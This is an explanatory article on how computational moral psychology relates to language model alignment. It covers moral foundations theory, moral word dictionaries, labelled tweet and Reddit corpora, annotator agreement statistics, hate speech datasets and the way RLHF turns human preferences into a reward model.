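# How computational moral psychology fed into language model alignment

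## Moral psychology, language model alignment and what counts as influence

Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people make moral judgments. Its computational branch, which took shape from about 2009, looks for those judgments in large amounts of text. Researchers count morally loaded words, train people to label posts, and build programs that predict the labels. Language model alignment is a younger field. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write its own, and alignment is the effort to make what it writes match what its developers, its users or society would want.

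Computational moral psychology and language model alignment use similar methods. In both fields, people read short texts and record a judgment, researchers turn the judgments into data, and a program learns to predict the judgments people would make. Alignment may have inherited this method from moral psychology or come to it another way. The evidence is scattered across datasets, annotation guidelines, author lists and bibliographies, and interpreting it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

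### What people judge and what is right

The *Morality* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two senses of the word "morality". The normative sense refers to what actually is good or bad, and the descriptive sense to what people consider good or bad. For example, "Seventy of a hundred respondents thought it wrong to read a partner's messages" is a descriptive claim that anyone can check by counting. Counting respondents can't settle the normative claim "It is wrong to read a partner's messages", because the seventy may be mistaken.

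*Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) uses this distinction to separate moral psychology from moral philosophy. Moral philosophers ask which actions are right and defend an answer. Consequentialists look to outcomes, deontologists to duties and rules, and virtue ethicists to character. Moral psychologists ask how people arrive at their judgments and leave open whether the judgments are correct. In practice, the *Moral Psychology* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a field that routinely mixes empirical and normative work. Since about 2000, though, the term has become more closely associated with a new wave of empirical research (Finlay, 2012, *Metaethics*), which is the kind of work that produces datasets.

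The distinction is easy to miss once a program starts to predict. If developers train one on thousands of recorded judgments and then describe a situation that none of the respondents saw, it may return "it's wrong", and the user cannot tell whether this is a prediction of public opinion or a moral verdict. Vida and colleagues surveyed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language). They found that in several, the researchers placed their work in descriptive or applied ethics, but their models produced moral judgments about new cases with no normative argument to support them. The most widely discussed case is Delphi, a 2021 program that answers moral questions.

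A prediction of what most people would say seems to stay descriptive, however the program words it, as long as nobody treats the output as guidance. This is much harder to argue in alignment, because a developer who trains a model on the answers people preferred is using a record of their preferences as a target for what the model ought to do. Doing so involves a normative decision, whether or not anyone has argued for it.

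### Moral foundations theory

Of the 92 papers that Vida and colleagues surveyed, 49 built on moral foundations theory. This psychological theory sorts moral intuitions into a few families, five in the version that most datasets use. The examples in the table are adapted from scenes in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, where respondents rated each scene from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong".

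| Foundation | Concern | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering | A zoo trainer jabs a dolphin so that it will perform for customers. |
| Fairness | Justice, and not cheating | A boy jumps the queue because a friend of his works there. |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid people are back home. |
| Authority | Respect for rank and tradition | An employee tries to undermine her boss's ideas in front of colleagues. |
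| Purity | Keeping the body and sacred things from contamination | A morgue worker eats a pizza off a corpse. |

The theory grew out of a dispute over how many basic concerns morality has. Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who founded the modern field, thought there was one, justice. Carol Gilligan argued for a separate ethic of care. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, drawing on research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, added ethics of community and divinity, which Kohlberg's approach had largely missed. In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed this work alongside evolutionary biology and proposed five foundations. They compared these to the taste receptors on the tongue, since cuisines differ enormously but all have to appeal to the same few receptors.

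In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and accept that it would fail if any of them proved false. The first is that the moral mind has an innate first draft, because evolution prepares people to learn some values more easily than others. They compare this to an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys learned to fear a plastic snake after a single video of a frightened adult, but did not learn to fear flowers from a similar video. The second is that culture edits the draft. For example, a girl in a traditional Hindu household who often bows to her elders develops a feel for hierarchy that a girl in a secular American home may never acquire. The third is that quick intuitions come before reasoning, which people mostly use to justify themselves to others. The fourth is that there are several moral foundations because human ancestors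 faced several recurring social problems.

The last claim is the most contested, and it matters most for anyone who labels text. Some psychologists still hold that all moral judgment comes down to one thing, either perceived harm or fairness. If they are right, a dataset with five moral categories imposes divisions that moral judgment doesn't have, and a program that learns the categories learns a convention. Graham and colleagues expected their list to change. Haidt had already proposed liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012 (a man who forbids his wife to wear any clothing he hasn't approved would violate it), and in 2023 psychologists working on the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality. Datasets based on the same theory can therefore use different categories, depending on when they were made.

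Graham and colleagues also call their project "descriptive, not normative". The finding that people condemn the morgue worker describes their moral judgments. Nothing in the theory implies that purity ought to carry moral weight, or that a machine should give it any.

### Several annotators and one label

Researchers have no answer key for whether a tweet expresses a concern for purity, so they ask several people, known as annotators, and combine their answers. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020), at least three trained annotators read each of 35,108 tweets. The labels were decided by a loose form of majority vote, in which a category counted as present if at least half of a tweet's annotators had marked it, so two votes out of four were enough.

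Annotators can disagree even when they are all careful. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a post that calls current events around abortion "reprehensible". A secular liberal who wrote this would probably be concerned about women's rights, and so about fairness, while a conservative Christian might be concerned about purity. Annotators can't tell which from the text alone, and Hoover and colleagues warn that training them until they agree would hide the ambiguity.

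Researchers still need to know how much agreement there is, and the raw percentage misleads, because two people who answered at random would agree some of the time. The usual remedy is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two annotators each judge the same 100 tweets for purity, kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance (Viera and Garrett, 2005).

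| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 3 | 4 |
| First annotator: no | 3 | 90 |

The two annotators agree on 93 of the 100 tweets, so observed agreement is 0.93. The first says yes to 7 tweets and the second to 6. If each had given those answers at random, both would say yes with probability 0.07 × 0.06, or about 0.004, and both would say no with probability 0.93 × 0.94, or about 0.874. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.88. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.42, a middling score despite the 93% agreement.

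Some researchers find ordinary kappa too harsh on rare categories and report a prevalence-adjusted version, which is 2 × observed agreement − 1. For the two annotators it gives 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86. The formula is ordinary kappa with chance agreement fixed at 0.5, the value it would have if annotators said yes to half of all tweets. When a category really is that common, the two figures are the same. When it is rare, annotators say no to nearly everything, so real chance agreement approaches 1. The gap between chance and perfect agreement is then small, and a few disagreements lower ordinary kappa sharply. The adjusted figure doesn't take the category's rarity into account. If the two annotators had never marked the same tweet as purity, with 4 marked only by the first, 3 only by the second and 93 by neither, the adjusted figure would still be 0.86, while ordinary kappa would drop just below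 zero.

Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009) found the same gap in medicine. In *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, they compared diagnoses in the discharge records of 4,008 hospital patients with the patients' charts. For hypertension, which the charts showed in 30% of patients, kappa was 0.72 and the adjusted version 0.78. For anaemia from blood loss, present in about 1%, they were 0.22 and 0.97. When the researchers drew a sample in which half the records listed hypertension, the gap disappeared. They advise against treating the two statistics as measures of the same thing, and recommend also reporting how often raters agree on the positive cases alone. By that measure, the two tweet annotators score 0.46.

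Most moral categories are rare. Among the Black Lives Matter tweets that Hoover and colleagues collected, annotators labeled 108 of 5,257 as purity by majority vote. Kappa for purity was 0.28, while the adjusted kappa was 0.91. Hoover and colleagues interpret the adjusted figures as reasonably high agreement. That reading is generous, because a figure like 0.91 mostly reflects the many tweets that annotators agreed had nothing to do with purity.

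### How human judgments train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns people's judgments into a change in a model's behaviour. Developers start with a language model that can already write, and proceed in three steps:

1. People read two or more answers that the model has given to the same request and record which they think is better. These records are the preference data.
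2. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to give every answer a single score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model resembles a moral sentiment classifier, a program that predicts which moral concerns a text expresses. Both replace human readers, who would be too expensive to consult a million times. Psychologists use a classifier to measure existing text, so its errors distort their findings, whereas a reward model's errors carry over into the behavior of the language model it is used to train. The preference data behind a reward model also reflect more than moral judgment. An annotator may prefer an answer because it is kinder, shorter or more accurate, and the reason isn't recorded with the choice.

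Agreement figures from the two kinds of work need careful comparison. If two answers are shown in random order, annotators pick each position about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5. Two people who agree on 70 of 100 comparisons then have a kappa of about 0.4, which is close to the kappa for the purity annotators, who agreed 93% of the time.

### From 2009 to 2026

- 2009: Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, report that American liberals lean on care and fairness while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly. One of their four studies counts words in sermons, using a list later known as the Moral Foundations Dictionary.
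- 2017: Thomas Davidson and colleagues publish a study of automated hate speech detection on Twitter. Separately, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips.
- 2019: OpenAI researchers apply that comparison method to language models.
- 2020: Hoover and colleagues publish their labelled tweets.
- 2021: Delphi appears, and critics object to its verdicts.
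- 2022: OpenAI trains its InstructGPT models with RLHF and releases ChatGPT. Vida and colleagues count 27 papers on morality in language processing for the year, the most in their survey.
- 2023 to 2026: Developers collect comparisons from models as well as from people, and researchers score the values that models express with questionnaires, invented scenarios and real conversations.

The timing allows for moral psychology to have shaped alignment, since the word counts came eight years before the video clips. But if the method came from the study of moral judgment, it is odd that it appeared in work on robots and video games.

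### Four kinds of influence

"Influence" here covers four kinds of link between two pieces of work, from strongest to weakest: reuse of data, reuse of a procedure, movement of researchers from one to the other, and citation alone. A stronger link ties the two more firmly together, but it did not necessarily make more difference. A reused dataset, for example, may be a tiny part of what a model learns from.

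Data reuse is the strongest evidence of influence because others can check it and because later researchers inherit the choices made in collecting the data. Hoover and colleagues, for instance, took almost 5,000 of their tweets from a set that Davidson and colleagues had gathered for hate speech research. They inherited the earlier team's way of finding tweets, but their own annotators supplied new labels.

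Influence is harder to establish when a developer reuses a procedure. If the developer adopts a psychologist's annotation guide or questionnaire nearly word for word, the link is close to certain, but a generic method is much weaker evidence. Kappa dates from 1960, and Chen and colleagues used it on hospital records, so a team that reports kappa for its preference data may have learned it from almost any field. The same is true of hiring several annotators and taking a majority vote.

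People carry skills and habits between fields, often without writing them down. Morteza Dehghani, one of the psychologists behind the labelled tweets, held posts in both psychology and computer science at the University of Southern California when he co-wrote the chapter *Into The Wild* with Hoover and colleagues. A career like that makes a transfer possible, but showing that one happened would require identifying the method that moved. Methods can also move from computer science into psychology. *Into The Wild* urged moral psychologists to adopt computational methods, including language processing, so a technique used in both moral psychology and alignment may have started in computer science.

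Citation is the weakest evidence of influence because it shows that someone knew of a work, or at least its title, but little about how they used it. For example, Vida and colleagues found a 2016 paper that called moral foundations theory an ethical framework, although the theory describes people's moral intuitions rather than prescribing right action.

A rival explanation to all four is that two fields with the same problem reached similar methods independently. Both needed to turn subjective judgments into numbers, and there are a limited number of ways to do that. Blumenau and Lauderdale, two political scientists, asked people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of short scenes, each describing a violation of some moral foundation. They analysed the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that converts many pairwise choices into a score for each item. Developers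 commonly train reward models on the same principle. Despite this close likeness, both groups could have taken the model from general statistics, where it dates from 1952, without having heard of each other.

Shared peculiarities are the best evidence against independent invention. Two teams may both decide to use three annotators, but they are unlikely to come up separately with the same odd category, the same guideline wording or the same mistake in a word list. If their methods share only good general practice, it is at least as likely that the teams developed them independently or drew on a common source in statistics as that one team borrowed from the other.

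## Moral word lists and labelled tweets

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek wanted to study moral language in ordinary use as well as answers to questionnaires. For the last study in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, they first tried speeches from American party conventions, but found them too full of policy proposals and appeals to the political centre. They instead collected 69 sermons from Unitarian Universalist churches, which are politically liberal, and 34 from the conservative Southern Baptists.

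### Counting words in sermons

The three psychologists wrote a list of words for each moral foundation before reading any of the sermons. Graham and five assistants gathered synonyms, antonyms and associations from thesauruses and from conversations with colleagues. Graham and Haidt then crossed out words that seemed too remote from a foundation or that usually mean something else. They cut "just", for example, because it more often means "only" than "fair". The 295 words and word stems that remained became the Moral Foundations Dictionary. A program counted how often they occurred, as a percentage of all the words in each church's sermons.

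| Foundation | Unitarian word share | Baptist word share | Unitarian rating in context | Baptist rating in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Four of the five counts matched the theory's predictions, but for loyalty the Unitarians used more than twice as many of the listed words as the Baptists. The psychologists then picked the 23 words that contributed most to the differences and had raters read all 3,281 uses in context, without knowing which church a passage came from. The raters gave a passage 1 if it supported the foundation's concern and −1 if it rejected it. Unitarian preachers often used words like "individual" and "group" to argue against putting the group first. On these ratings,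 the Baptists scored higher for loyalty, as the theory predicted.

One Unitarian preacher urged the congregation not to let any "government authority" tell them what to believe, and the program counted this as a word for authority. Human readers corrected the error, but people count words largely to avoid that kind of reading. A word count can show that a speaker used a moral word, but not whether the speaker holds the value or whether the value is right.

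According to Wang and Inbar, later tests of the link between political ideology and moral language also gave inconsistent results, which depended on the dictionary the researchers used. They add that counts become unreliable when the listed words are uncommon, because the result then depends on exactly which words are on the list. In the sermons, each foundation's list made up less than 1% of the words.

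### Seed words and crowds

A fixed list also misses every word its makers didn't think of. In 2018 a team that included Joe Hoover and Morteza Dehghani, who also worked on the Twitter corpus, published an alternative, distributed dictionary representations. It relies on word embeddings, in which a program reads a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar surroundings get similar lists. Researchers choose a few seed words for a foundation and average their numbers to get a list *f*. They average the numbers of all the words in a tweet to get a list *d*, and then compare the two:

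similarity = (*f* · *d*) / (|*f*| × |*d*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A tweet about carrying blankets to strangers can therefore score well on care without containing any seed words. But averaging discards word order, so "protect the weak from the strong" and "protect the strong from the weak" get the same score.

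In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. They measured AUC, the probability that a random text with a given foundation scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Scoring texts by similarity to seed words gave only 0.51 to 0.59, and plain word counts did better. However, Hoover and colleagues had found in 2020 that a classifier trained on similarity scores distinguished moral from non-moral tweets better than one trained on word counts.

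The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) was built from words highlighted by 854 people in the United States rather than words chosen by experts. Its developers argued that moral judgment is quick and intuitive, so experts considering isolated words are badly placed to capture it. Each participant received news articles, with one foundation per article, and was asked to highlight the passages that expressed it. Each word in the dictionary has five weights between 0 and 1, one per foundation, instead of a place on a single list.

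The dictionaries share few words. Nguyen and colleagues compared the eMFD with the released version of the original, which has nearly 600 entries, and with an expanded second version of more than 2,000. About 90% of the eMFD's words appear in neither of the others, and the second version contains less than half of the original's words. The second version also lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, which reflects its makers' stereotypes at least as much as anyone's moral concerns.

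### The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus

To test such methods, researchers need texts that people have already judged. Hoover and colleagues provided 35,108 labelled tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. They chose seven topics, some associated with the left, some with the right and some with neither. They split each foundation into a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. An eleventh label marked a tweet as non-moral.

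| Topic | Tweets | Non-moral | Most common moral label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 4,424 | 39% | Harm |
| Black Lives Matter | 5,257 | 30% | Harm |
| Baltimore protests | 5,593 | 69% | Betrayal |
| 2016 presidential election | 5,358 | 47% | Cheating |
| Hurricane Sandy | 4,591 | 19% | Betrayal |
| #MeToo | 4,891 | 33% | Degradation |
| Hate speech (the Davidson data) | 4,961 | 90% | Harm |

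These percentages don't describe Twitter as a whole. A random sample would have contained too little moral language, so Hoover and colleagues scored the tweets on each topic with distributed dictionary representations. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten virtues and vices, plus 500 with scores near zero. The corpus therefore overrepresents tweets that resemble the seed words and is more likely to miss moral tweets in less predictable language. A classifier that does well on the corpus may do worse on tweets not selected this way.

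The annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California who attended repeated training sessions. Their guide listed a few anchor words for each category, such as "save" and "protect" for care. They were to label what a tweet states and be wary of guessing what its author meant, but they still had to use common sense. For example, a writer who is going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is "TOO CUTE" is not expressing a concern with harm. The guide also states that moral language can be disingenuous. Even a perfect label would therefore identify only the values a writer wishes to display.

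Hoover and colleagues told annotators to aim for consistency, but not to adopt rules of thumb that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgment. Training, according to the guide, should "stop short of fabricating agreement". They reasoned that no objective standard exists for whether a tweet expresses purity. Consensus is the closest substitute, so when trained annotators disagree, the link between the tweet and the foundation may be weak or even illusory. Developers who collect preference data must also choose whether to treat disagreement as error or keep it as information.

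They also published a profile of 13 annotators. Ten placed themselves left of centre, one was moderate and two were right of centre. On a questionnaire that scores each foundation from 0 to 5, the group averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. The people deciding which tweets expressed purity therefore cared little about it themselves, on average. They may still have labelled it well, since recognising a value doesn't require sharing it.

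The question has proved harder to answer. Hoover and colleagues said they were providing each annotator's answers so that others could study how a person's background affects the labels. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, modelled the corpus annotator by annotator but did not have access to those answers. They also found 23 annotators in the data, not 13, so the published profile may leave out ten of them.

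### Ties and training labels

Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two annotators. For the whole corpus, they report an overall kappa of 0.27, with 0.46 for harm and 0.16 for purity. These figures may be wrong, because the whole-corpus column is identical to the Hurricane Sandy column, which looks like a copying error. Agreement was low regardless, with overall kappa ranging from 0.16 for All Lives Matter to 0.38 for Black Lives Matter across the seven topics. For authority in the hate speech data, kappa was −0.10, which is worse than chance.

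A tweet received a label if at least half of its annotators chose it, so an even split counted as a yes. If two of four annotators marked a tweet as purity and the other two saw nothing moral in it, the tweet entered the data as an example of purity. A program that learns from the label can't distinguish this tweet from one that all four marked. A category needed two votes whether a tweet had three annotators or four, so the share that had to agree was lower with four. Most election tweets had four annotators. Among the moral labels on election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% came from ties.

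Hoover and colleagues scored several classifiers against these labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tweets flagged by a classifier that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's tweets that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier, and low precision or low recall lowers it. The table gives the scores for all topics combined. The neural network is an LSTM, which processes a text word by word and learns from the training data which features matter.

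| Input to the classifier | Any moral content | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from the original dictionary | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Similarity to seed words | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Full text (neural network) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The network was good at telling moral tweets from non-moral ones, but much worse at identifying which foundation was involved. For purity, its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.28, so when it flagged a tweet it usually matched the majority vote, but it missed almost three quarters of the cases. Hoover and colleagues had warned against fabricated agreement, yet they trained and scored all their classifiers on majority-vote labels, which don't record disagreement. They chose majority vote because it is simple and well known, and recommended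 that others try a more sensitive method.

Six years later, Ren and colleagues added a component to BERT that adjusts each prediction according to who is doing the labelling. BERT is a language model that researchers often fine-tune, or train further on labelled examples, to classify text. The average F1 score for predicting individual annotators' labels rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the score for purity rose from 0.56 to 0.73. If the annotators' disagreement had been random noise, knowing who the annotator was would not have helped.

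It is less clear what the component learned. A much simpler version, which only captured how readily each annotator used each label, reached 0.67, and plain label frequencies did about as well. Some annotators mark moral content freely and others sparingly, which could reflect their moral outlook or just their working habits. Ren and colleagues couldn't tell which without the questionnaire answers. The more detailed model also became worse at predicting the majority label, partly because it had to guess how annotators would label tweets on topics they had never seen. A project that needs one label per text therefore can't simply switch to this method.

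### Reddit and Mformer

After the tweets, Dehghani's group at the University of Southern California labelled longer texts. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues collected comments from 12 forums on American politics, French politics and everyday life. The revised version contains 16,123 comments. They replaced the fairness foundation with two, equality and proportionality, and added "thin morality" for comments that pass a moral judgment without appealing to any foundation. Annotators also recorded how confident they were.

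Trager and colleagues repeat the warning about inflated agreement almost word for word, a clear example of a procedure passing from one project to the next, though within a single laboratory. But they trained 27 students and kept five, chosen partly for how well they agreed with other annotators. This is in tension with the warning, because selecting people for agreement can inflate it much as training them to agree can, by excluding those who read the comments differently. Details about the five are available on request. They again trained the main classifiers on majority votes.

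These classifiers also generalize poorly from one corpus to the other. A BERT model trained on the tweets had an F1 of 0.75 for care on other tweets, but 0.43 on Reddit. For fairness, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.34. The new division of fairness explains some of that drop, but the definition of care had hardly changed, so much of what the model had learned about care must have been specific to Twitter and the seven topics the tweets covered.

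Nguyen and colleagues responded by pooling 87,135 texts from the tweets, the Reddit comments and the news articles behind the eMFD. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on these texts to produce five classifiers, one per foundation, which they called Mformer. The classifiers' AUCs on held-out texts were between 0.83 and 0.85, well above any dictionary's.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer on labels made by a different rule, however. They counted a foundation as present in a tweet or comment if even one annotator had marked it. By that rule, 22% of the tweets express purity or its violation. The majority-vote counts for purity and degradation, from the same tweets and annotators, add up to less than 9% of the corpus.

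The choice of tool can change a study's conclusions too. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. With the second version of the dictionary, posts about family and marriage seemed to involve every foundation except fairness, but with Mformer only loyalty stood out. The two tools gave different results for most of the forum's 47 topics, and the team suggests that many earlier findings based on moral foundations need rechecking.

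### Language models as annotators

By 2025, researchers could ask a language model which foundations a text expresses without training it for the task. Small models did this poorly. In the revised Reddit study, two open models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored at most 0.41 for care when given no examples, while a fine-tuned BERT scored 0.62. Larger models did better, provided that researchers prompted them in the right way.

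Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, found that a model detects moral foundations better when it judges all five in one request. When they asked GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, about each foundation separately, its F1 on the Reddit comments was 0.21 for authority and 0.14 for purity. Asking about all five together raised these scores to 0.43 and 0.38. To find out why, they asked separate questions again but told the model which other foundations it had already detected. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the model uses the tendency of moral concerns to occur together.

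Mformer still outperformed the prompted model on the three kinds of text used to train Mformer. The prompted model did better on most new kinds, such as short invented scenarios and moral rules of thumb, where it also usually outperformed a copy of itself that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned on 30,000 labelled examples. For a researcher with an unfamiliar kind of text, the older corpora may now be more useful for testing a classifier than for training one. Adding definitions of the foundations to the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's training text already included the theory. If so, moral psychology can enter language models without a labelled dataset, although this result is only indirect evidence of that. The team deliberately limited the task to identifying whether a foundation is relevant, and left people to judge whether anyone had acted rightly.

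Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, with the people who had labelled the tweets, the Reddit comments and the news articles. Instead of taking a majority vote, they estimated how probable each label was and how reliable each annotator was, both at once. For a given text, the calculation is:

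probability of a label ∝ how common the label is × how likely each annotator was to answer as they did if that label were true

Suppose that purity occurs in 10% of texts, and that each annotator marks it in half of the texts that contain it and 5% of those that don't. If only one of three annotators marks purity in a text, the probability that it is present is about 24%. If two do, it is about 85%. A majority vote would label the first case "no" and the second "yes", without recording how uncertain each label is.

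When Skorski and Landowska added each model as one more annotator, it typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, the models missed 19% of the moral content that was present according to the calculation, while people missed 53%, but the models raised more false alarms, 16% against 10%. The models ranked lower on the simpler question of whether a text had any moral content. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked in the middle of the Twitter annotators, and the other two models ranked near the bottom on Reddit.

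A high rank in this comparison means that a model's answers are close to an estimated consensus. The calculation assumes that every text has one true label, so dissenting annotators count as mistaken. Hoover and colleagues had denied that such a label exists. They had also asked their annotators for "some degree of conservatism", to avoid making moral categories look more common than they were. The models did not receive this instruction, and some of what counts as human error is probably annotators following it.

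Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review posts in which the models had found far more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the models. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 assigned all five foundations to a comment that calls a therapist's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful", while the annotators assigned none. The annotators probably noticed the moral judgment, since the comment contains the word "immoral". If it comes from the Reddit corpus, as its style suggests, they may have labelled it as thin morality, a category that the comparison left out.

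## Hate speech datasets and experiments on the people who label them

Social media companies have to decide which posts are hateful, but they host far too many for people to read. Researchers therefore built labelled datasets to train toxicity classifiers, programs that score how hateful, rude or abusive a text is. The people who labelled these datasets disagreed much as the moral foundations annotators did. But hate speech researchers also experimented on the annotators, changing what they were told or measuring what they believed to see how the labels varied.

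### Searching for hateful posts

Hate speech is rare, so a random sample of posts contains too little of it to train a classifier. For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy instead searched Twitter for 17 terms, including slurs, phrases such as "islam terrorism", and "MKR", a hashtag for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. The two researchers labelled 16,914 tweets themselves as racist, sexist or neither, using eleven criteria drawn partly from critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how racism works through ordinary institutions. Some criteria, such as whether a tweet contains a slur, are easy to apply, but others call for judgment, such as whether a tweet criticises a minority without a well-founded argument.

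All 1,972 racist tweets came from just nine users. The most frequent words in these tweets included "islam", "muslims" and "prophet", and the classifier relied heavily on fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". It may have learned what nine people liked to tweet about rather than what makes a tweet racist. The reported kappa of 0.84 measures how far one reviewer, a gender studies student, agreed with labels the researchers had already assigned. This is weaker evidence of reliability than the same agreement between independent annotators, because a reviewer who sees an existing label may be inclined to leave it alone.

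For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three paid online workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The majority labeled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive language. Some tweets were in the sample only because the list includes words like "bird" and "charlie". This helps explain why Hoover and colleagues' annotators found no moral content in 90% of the tweets they took from this dataset.

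The search terms also limit what a classifier can learn. Davidson and colleagues' classifier found 61% of the tweets labeled as hate speech, but fewer than half of the tweets it flagged had that label. It tended to miss hatred expressed without slurs, such as a tweet calling everyone in the United States who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant "foreign filth". The team recommended looking for training data that doesn't depend on particular keywords.

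Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had already used a different sampling method in *Ex Machina* (2016). They worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and at Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind the toxicity classifier Perspective. They took one random sample of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and a second sample of comments that users had written there around the time moderators blocked them for personal attacks. The second sample can include abuse in any wording, but only from people whom moderators had blocked.

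| Dataset | How researchers found the texts | Texts | Who labelled each text | Share labelled hateful or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 17 search terms | 16,914 | The two researchers, then a reviewer | 32% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Terms from Hatebase | 24,802 | At least three crowd workers | 5% |
| Wikipedia, random | Random sample | 37,611 | Ten crowd workers | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia, blocked users | Comments around a block | 78,126 | Ten crowd workers | 16.9% |

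Annotators agreed moderately on the Wikipedia comments, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on the majority label and others on the share of annotators who saw an attack, so that a comment with seven votes out of ten counted as 0.7 instead of 1. In all four pairs they compared, the classifier trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority label. The gains were small (AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.966 for one type), but they show that majority vote discards useful information. Hoover and colleagues still trained on majority votes four years later.

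### African American English

Crowd workers usually see a post without knowing who wrote it, which matters for words that are insulting from an outsider but friendly within a group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In the Davidson data, this likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

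A classifier they trained on this data repeated the pattern. Among tweets annotators had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English, but 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

These figures don't prove that annotators were biased, because the researchers who built the dataset had searched for listed terms, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets in each dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of crowd workers. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, with a note that dialect can hint at the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five workers from each group judged each tweet, and the table gives their answers for tweets in African American English.

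| What workers considered | Said it could offend someone | Said it offended them |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced how often they took offence themselves. The tweets were identical, so the text alone had not determined the labels. It's less clear why the answers differed. The workers, three quarters of whom were white, may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise.

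### Annotators' beliefs

In a second 2016 paper, Waseem compared feminist activists with crowd workers as annotators. Davidson and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that amateurs are often unreliable at identifying abuse, but the two groups may simply have different standards. To distinguish different standards from careless answers, researchers need to measure annotators' beliefs separately from their labels.

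For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five only contained swearing. The participants then answered questionnaires, most of which came from earlier psychological research. One used items from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. Others measured empathy, traditional values and attitudes to free speech.

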